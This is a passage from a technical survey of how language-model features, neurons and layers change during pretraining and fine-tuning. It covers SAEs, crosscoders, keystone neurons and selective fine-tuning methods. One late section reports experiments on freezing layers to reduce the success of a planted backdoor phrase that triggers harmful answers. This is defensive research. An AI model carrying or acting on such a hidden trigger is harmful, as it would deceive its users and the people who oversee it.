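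| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | 6% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 92% | 94.5% |

The SAEs also became more accurate, mainly in Qwen-2.5-7B. In that model, error outside the dominant direction fell by 34 percent, and replacing the real activations with the SAE's output damaged the model's predictions 44 percent less. In the other models, that error fell by 0.8 to 4.9 percent. An ordinary SAE wastes capacity on tokens with massive activations, using about 63 of its 64 allowed features to rebuild the dominant direction.

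Bypass also helped with steering. Delisle and Tan picked five of the top 50 features and copied their values from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse, to see whether the model would switch between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, bypass raised the success rate from 0 to 37.5 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, where the dominant direction is weaker, the rate was 64 to 65 percent with or without bypass.

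Anyone with an existing SAE can get most of the gain in reproducibility without retraining it, by dropping from the importance ranking any feature that is even slightly aligned with the dominant direction. This excludes 1 to 4 percent of features, and 77.5 to 96 percent of the new top 50 recur. Across the whole dictionary, though, only 44 to 68 percent of features recur even with bypass. Bypass also made almost no difference to how well 20 features could classify texts by topic or sentiment.

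### When leaving out the first token is enough

Delisle and Tan also tested whether leaving out the first token removes the dominant direction. The table gives the leading direction's share of the variance:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start-of-text marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
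| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

This works for GPT-2, but for Llama-3.1-8B only if the text begins with the special marker its tokenizer normally adds. It fails for Qwen-2.5-7B and Pythia-1.4B, which evidently have very large activations at later tokens too.

Filtering tokens by vector length is safer than filtering them by position. In Qwen3-8B, about 0.8 percent of tokens have vectors more than five times the median length. Leaving them out cut the leading direction's share at layer 7 from 99.7 to 2.9 percent. A study of the top-k share could apply the same filter at both checkpoints and report results with and without the filtered tokens.

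### Following features across checkpoints

An SAE trained on one checkpoint can fail on another, as McCann found in Pythia. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for many checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. The method works as follows:

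1. Run every checkpoint on the same text and save the middle layer's activation for each token.
2. Combine the 32 activations for a token into one list of feature strengths, most of them zero. All checkpoints share this list.
3. Reconstruct each checkpoint's activation separately. Every feature has its own vector at each checkpoint, and the reconstruction is the sum of these vectors, multiplied by the feature strengths, plus a fixed vector for that checkpoint.
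4. Train the crosscoder to reduce the reconstruction error, with a penalty on each feature's strength multiplied by the length of its vector.

The penalty pushes a feature's vector toward zero at any checkpoint where the feature isn't useful, so the vector's length shows when the feature appears, grows and fades. The vector's direction shows how the model's representation of the feature changes.

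Ge and colleagues found two common patterns in how features develop during training. Some features are already present in the randomly initialized network, dip and recover around step 128, and then slowly fade. Others begin to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appear between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help the model continue a repeated sequence appear later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

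Most features that form during training last for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. Because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that formed at step 1,000 would have to be present at nearly every later checkpoint to last that long. The vectors of most features turn sharply around step 1,000, to nearly a right angle with their earlier directions, and then rotate slowly for the rest of training.

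These features look much more stable than the neurons that Wilam tracked. Both results can be right, since different neurons can add up to the same direction in the residual stream. A crosscoder can also represent a feature as the same one while its vector rotates. If a vector of length 1 rotates until its cosine similarity with its old direction is 0.7, the difference between the two vectors has a length of 0.77. A change vector would show a large change, probably spread over many coordinates, while the crosscoder would show a single persistent feature.

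Crosscoders can also miss a change that is the same for every input. The reconstruction for each checkpoint includes its own fixed vector, which can account for a constant shift without any feature changing.

The dominant direction also causes problems for crosscoders. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on Pythia-1.4B at step 71,000 and at the end of training. When they used a new random seed, 2.7 percent of the 50 most important features recurred without bypass, compared with 93 percent with it. Ge and colleagues studied the middle layers of two Pythia models in which one direction dominates, so their most prominent features might also fail to recur, although their penalty on feature strength may prevent this. Delisle and Tan found that a similar penalty in SAEs raised the share of top features that recur in GPT-2 from 6 to 95 percent, because tiles need more total strength than a single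 aligned feature.

### The case against neurons

Researchers turned to learned features because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two results from 2023. In a small one-layer model, a human rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the median neuron did. In a project at OpenAI, only about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

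The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that mixes several neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart and only one concept is active at a time. Measuring along the active concept's direction gives 1, while the other two directions each give −0.5, which a cutoff at zero removes. But each neuron responds to at least two of the concepts, so neither neuron represents a single concept.

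If superposition is common, counting the neurons that changed is a poor way to tell what a model learned, because one new concept could change many neurons slightly and several unrelated concepts could change the same neuron.

### The case for neurons

Several studies from 2026 argue that neurons are better units than this suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* looked for the smallest set of units that reproduces Llama 3.1-8B's handling of subject-verb agreement when every other unit stays at its average. With a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect results, which is about as few units as with SAE features. (The study counts the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units.)

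The same study also supports the distinction between neurons and coordinates. With an older method, circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP blocks' output.

Cammarata argues that superposition was a misreading of the early evidence. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (each the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata notes that these rough estimates depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

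A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things may have extended its original function during training. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". If this is typical, a neuron's activation could change greatly on some texts while it keeps its original function on others.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel, but both times it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that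 making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so being able to interpret individual neurons does not imply that a fact is stored in only a few of them.

### How many neurons a model needs at once

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a small share of them matters for any given token. This matters for interpretability because people may be unable to follow a model that uses too many neurons at once, even if each neuron is readable. In a test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, they kept only the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts for a token, and the loss rose by 2.9 percent.

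inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to stay within the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. So larger models are sparser in relative terms but involve more neurons per token. This doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has one main job, but it does weaken the hope that a few dozen neurons could summarize a large model's activity.

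The argument for interpreting individual neurons doesn't extend to individual coordinates of the residual stream. Pythia-160M has 36,864 MLP neurons that all write to a residual stream of 768 coordinates. At most 768 output vectors can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' outputs must overlap in the stream even if every neuron has a single function.

Neurons have a practical advantage over learned features for measuring change because they exist at every checkpoint, require no extra training, and leave no reconstruction error. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original model. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, and that the comparison helps an auditor find hidden behaviors. The approach should work best over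 short stretches of training such as fine-tuning, because a neuron's function may change over a long pretraining run.

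## What concentrated change means for editing and selective fine-tuning

A neuron stays in the same position in the network across checkpoints, so a developer can train or edit a few neurons and freeze everything else. That would take less compute than full fine-tuning and should be less likely to harm the model's other abilities. But it depends on choosing the right neurons, and one that matters a great deal in the current model may be the wrong one to change.

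### Keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues, who disabled Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct by silencing 90 neurons, call such units "keystone neurons". Because they define neurons broadly, not all of these are MLP neurons. They find them with four prompts:

1. Give the model a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese.
2. Record each neuron's average absolute activation over the tokens the model generates.
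3. Within each type of matrix in each layer, keep the most active neurons for each prompt, then discard any that do not make the cut for all four.
4. Rank the remaining neurons by activation and silence a growing fraction of them until the model's performance collapses.

In the base version of Llama 3.1-8B, this selects 30 of 1,245,184 neurons. The largest set, in a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, has 11,483 neurons. Five separate groups of prompts of the same four kinds gave similar sets, with an average Jaccard index between 74 and 97 percent, depending on the model.

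Silencing the keystone neurons cut the score to zero on all four benchmarks in every model tested. In Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, getting the same result with randomly chosen neurons required silencing about 144,000 of them. The collapse is partly a product of the method, because step 4 involves looking for it, but the small number of keystone neurons needed is surprising.

A model that scores zero on MMLU has probably stopped giving usable answers, but it hasn't necessarily lost its knowledge. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. In Qwen3-8B, silencing 126 keystone neurons raised perplexity on web text only from 15.7 to 19.5, so the model could still predict text fairly well. In Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the damage was far more general, and perplexity rose from 11.8 to 522.

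Ji and colleagues conclude that keystone neurons form mostly in pretraining, because the sets in base and instruction-tuned models overlap heavily in the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 mixture-of-experts families. In Gemma 3, instruction tuning replaced many of them. They compared finished models, not pretraining checkpoints, so the evidence doesn't show when the neurons became keystones. The sets can also grow a lot in post-training. At least 60 of the 90 keystone neurons in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct are not among the base model's 30, and the set in Mixtral-8x7B grew from 151 to 6,400.

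### Training only the keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 10,000 mathematics examples and, separately, on 10,000 examples of judging whether a request is safe. These are some of the scores:

| Model and test | Before | All weights trained | Keystone neurons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, competition mathematics | 49.6% | 31.4% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, general knowledge | 70.9% | 62.5% | 69.8% |
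| Llama 3.1-8B, judging safety | 71.5% | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, grade-school mathematics | 29.3% | 45.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, judging safety | 52.0% | 69.2% | 73.4% |

The gains in safety judgments and in the smaller model's mathematics are substantial. In the larger model, selective fine-tuning beats full fine-tuning at mathematics mostly because full fine-tuning made the model worse. Selective fine-tuning improved on the original model by 1.6 points, or eight problems on a test of 500.

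Ji and colleagues also did not train an equal number of randomly chosen neurons as a control, so much of the benefit could come from training so few weights, regardless of which ones.

Full fine-tuning seems to change the keystone neurons about as much as the others. Their weights moved by 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ on average, compared with 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the rest. These averages may be unreliable, though. The reported figure for keystone-only training is 5 × 10⁻⁸, about 400 times smaller than a typical single Adam step at the learning rate used, so that average may include weights that stayed frozen.

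### Why a narrow edit should avoid them

A narrow edit, such as correcting one fact, should change the model's output on a few texts and leave the rest alone. Suppose the edit adds a vector v to a neuron's output vector. On a text x, the residual stream then moves by

a(x) · v

where a(x) is the neuron's activation. If v has length 0.5 and the neuron's activation is about 10 on every text, the edit moves the stream by 5 on every text. If the activation is 10 on texts about cakes and 0.1 elsewhere, the edit moves the stream by 5 on cake texts and by only 0.05 on others.

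Keystone neurons are a poor choice for editing or selective fine-tuning because their activations are high and vary relatively little between tokens, and because the model is sensitive to small changes in them. When Ji and colleagues multiplied the outputs of all the keystone neurons in two Qwen2.5 models by the same factor, performance fell steeply as the factor moved away from 1 in either direction. Doing the same to random neurons had a much milder effect.

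Even holding keystone neurons at their average activations cut all four scores of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct to zero, whereas LLaMA2-7B's massive activations can be replaced with averages with almost no loss in performance. The modest variation in keystone neurons' activations between tokens evidently matters. Training on thousands of varied examples can adjust these neurons without breaking the model, as the results above show, but an edit based on a single fact lacks that variety and could break it.

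### Locating first and tuning second

A common alternative is to fine-tune only the parts of a model that matter for one task. Developers measure which parts most affect the model's answers on that task, then freeze the rest. The weakness is that they measure before fine-tuning, and the model may use different parts afterward.

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B. They treated whole weight matrices, such as the query matrix of one attention head, as the units. They estimated how much each connection between two matrices affects the output, repeated this throughout fine-tuning, and combined the absolute changes in these estimates into a distance.

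The important connections shifted on every task, even on examples that Mistral-7B had answered correctly from the start. Wilam's carrier sets similarly kept changing after performance had leveled off. Attention usually changed more than the MLP blocks. On a set of factual questions, the distance was 1.20 × 10⁻⁵ for attention and 0.41 × 10⁻⁵ for MLP blocks.

Part of that difference may be noise. Two samples of arithmetic questions at the same checkpoint gave rankings that had a correlation of 0.45 for attention connections and 0.66 for MLP connections. Attention could therefore appear to change more even if training had the same effect on both.

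The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic while training it to retain its performance on science questions. Training the 800 matrices that mattered most before fine-tuning worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random matrices. When they varied the number of matrices from 500 to 4,000, accuracy was between 71 and 76 percent with the selected matrices and between 72 and 75 percent with random ones.

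Selection helped slightly more with factual knowledge. The researchers trained the model to forget either hazardous biology or the skill of completing a repeated name. The table gives its error rate on the material it was supposed to forget:

| Matrices trained | Biology | Repeated names |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 87.3% |
| Random selection | 71.6% | 95.2% |
| Most important before training | 73.6% | 95.5% |

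*Navigating by Old Maps* argues that locating first looks effective in other studies because they mostly test factual knowledge, which relies on the slower-changing MLP blocks. That is plausible, but an advantage of 2 points on one task and 0.3 on another is weak evidence for it.

The choice of which matrices to train can matter more when it draws on a completed fine-tuning run. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model, identified the matrices that had mattered most, then went back to the original model and trained only those. This clearly improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions. The method isn't practical because it requires completing the full fine-tuning first, but its results provide a target for methods that try to predict which matrices will matter.

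### Forecasting which units will matter

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried to predict the later ranking from a very short training run. They rank either whole matrices or single weights, which they call neurons. The method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on 1 percent of the data at 1 percent of the usual learning rate. The resulting change in the weights, Δθ, gives the direction of training.
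2. Estimate each unit's current effect on the task, E. This is the difference in its activation between a normal and an altered prompt, multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.
3. Compute S, the gradient of E with respect to the model's weights. Do this at the current weights θ and again at θ + KΔθ, which is K times as far along the same direction.
4. Predict the unit's effect after full fine-tuning as E + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ, which is the current effect plus the average slope times the distance.
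5. Repeat this for ten values of K and average the predictions.

The forecast assumes that training keeps moving in roughly the direction in which it started. To test it, the researchers fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B on four simple tasks and found the 50 most important matrices for each. The table shows how many of those 50 each ranking had in its own top 50:

| Task | Ranking before training | Ranking after the short run | Forecast |
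|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a repeated name | 22% | 18% | 28% |
| Matching a pronoun to a name | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| Naming the recipient of an object | 20% | 22% | 32% |
| Completing code documentation | 24% | 22% | 28% |

About four-fifths of the 50 most important matrices before fine-tuning were no longer in the top 50 afterward. The forecast was better but still missed about two-thirds of the final 50. For single weights, the ranking from before fine-tuning overlapped with the final one by 20 to 26 percent, and the forecast by 30 to 34 percent. Two random sets of 50 matrices would overlap by only a percent or two, so the old rankings still have some value. The comparison doesn't include repeated full fine-tunes, which would show how much the rankings vary between runs, so some of the mismatch may come from that variation.

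The forecast was much more successful as a guide to training. The researchers trained 20 percent of Mistral-7B's weights, chosen in different ways, and measured accuracy:

| Weights trained | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| Random 20% | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Top 20% before training | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| Top 20% after the short run | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Top 20% by forecast | 98.5% | 98.8% |

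Full fine-tuning is a weak baseline here. The arithmetic questions have seven options, so guessing would score about 14 percent. Its score of 15.7 percent means the model had barely learned the task. The comparison between different sets of 20 percent is more informative. Simply ranking the weights again after the short run gave most of the benefit in arithmetic. When the researchers used the rankings to decide how much LoRA capacity each matrix received, the short run scored 99.6 percent and the forecast scored 100 percent.

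It is unclear why the short run helped so much, since its rankings matched the final ones no better than the original rankings did. The overlap and accuracy tests used different tasks, which may explain the discrepancy. Overlap in the top 50 may also be a poor guide to which weights are useful to train.

Choosing K is also difficult. The researchers found suitable ranges by comparing forecasts with a finished fine-tune, which a developer facing a new task would not have. The best values were below about 10 for tasks the model could already do fairly well, and from 10 to 80 for tasks it could barely do. The researchers also trained a small model to predict K, but it too learned from finished fine-tunes.

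The working paper *Predicting Fine-Tuning Recruitment from Base-Model Gate Geometry* (Konrad, 2026) proposes a way to forecast, without a trial run, which MLP neurons fine-tuning will "recruit". Recruited neurons are those where the weight changes concentrate. Some are already active and take on a new role, and others are almost silent but close to switching on.

Ranking neurons by activation misses silent neurons that can respond strongly to a small change. In a gated MLP block such as SwiGLU, a neuron's activation is φ(g) · u, where g and u are two weighted sums of its inputs and φ is the nonlinear function. If training changes g by a small amount Δg, the activation changes by about φ′(g) · u · Δg. A common choice of φ is 0 at g = 0 but has a slope of 0.5 there, so the activation can change even when it starts at zero. Konrad's score therefore combines the gate's output with its slope and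 multiplies the result by the size of the gradient.

In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 398 of 9,216 neurons were recruited by at least one fine-tuning task. The 50 neurons with the highest scores included 41 of these, compared with 36 for the best activation-based method and about 2 for a random choice. In one layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, using the score identified 25 recruited neurons, and the best activation-based method identified 18. Because the recruited group combines several tasks, a correct prediction doesn't identify which task will recruit the neuron. A large change in a neuron's weights also doesn't establish that the neuron carries the new behavior.

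### Where selective tuning works better

It seems easier to predict which layers will matter most in fine-tuning than which neurons or matrices will. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on five datasets each, then restored the original weights in a few neighboring layers at a time and measured how much the loss rose. The layers that mattered most were similar across datasets, with average rank correlations from 0.61 to 0.87 depending on the model.

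One can find these layers before fine-tuning by using CKA to compare each layer's activations with its neighbors'. Fine-tuning tends to matter most in the layers that differ most from their neighbors. In the five models, all already instruction-tuned, the rank correlation between CKA similarity and the rise in loss ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. In the base version of LLaMA2-7B it was between −0.31 and 0.15, so the method may not work on a model that has only been pretrained.

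In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, training only the five layers that differed most reduced the loss faster than training the five that differed least, and came close to training all 32. Liu and colleagues also tested whether freezing those layers protects a model against a backdoor, a hidden phrase that triggers harmful answers. They fine-tuned three models on data containing such a phrase and measured how often the attack succeeded, as judged by GPT-4:

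| Layers frozen | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 22.0% | 74.3% |
| Five that differ least | 17.7% | 12.7% | 51.7% |
| Five that differ most | 9.0% | 2.2% | 42.7% |

Freezing the right layers helped in all three models, but in two of them, freezing the five layers that differ least gave most of the same protection. Both experiments are consistent with the right layers simply learning fastest, whatever the training data. If so, freezing them would also slow useful learning.

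An earlier method, *LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024), selects attention heads by briefly training scaling factors for the outputs of all heads and keeping the 3 to 10 percent of heads whose factors grow largest. It then discards the factors and trains one vector for each chosen head, which the model adds to that head's output at every token. With at most 500 training examples per task, *LOFIT* performed about as well as LoRA while training 20 to 200 times fewer parameters.

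Choosing heads this way gave an average accuracy of 73.4 percent across three models and three tasks, compared with 69.4 percent for random heads. The untrained models averaged about 38.5 percent, so random heads gave almost nine-tenths of the gain. The choice mattered much more on the task of avoiding common misconceptions, where LLaMA2-7B scored 58.1 percent with the heads selected for that task and 46.6 percent with random ones. Heads chosen for the other two tasks scored 45.8 and 47.1 percent, so heads that suit one task can be no better than random ones for another.

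### What to check before an edit

An editor can test a choice of units directly, with three checks:

1. Check that the units carry the behavior. Silence them, or patch their activations into a model that lacks the behavior. Do the same with equally many random units from the same layers and types of matrix. If the random units do about as well, the selection has added little.
2. Check that they still carry it at the checkpoint to be edited. Rank the units again using that checkpoint's weights, with two separate samples of prompts to measure the noise, and repeat this after any further training. Similar activations are not enough, since the models in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* kept a high cosine similarity while their active features changed considerably.
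3. Check that the edit spares unrelated text. Compare the loss on ordinary text and the scores on unrelated tasks before and after the edit, and read some of the model's answers. Perplexity alone could miss a serious failure, since Qwen3-8B still predicted text fairly well after its benchmark scores had fallen to zero.
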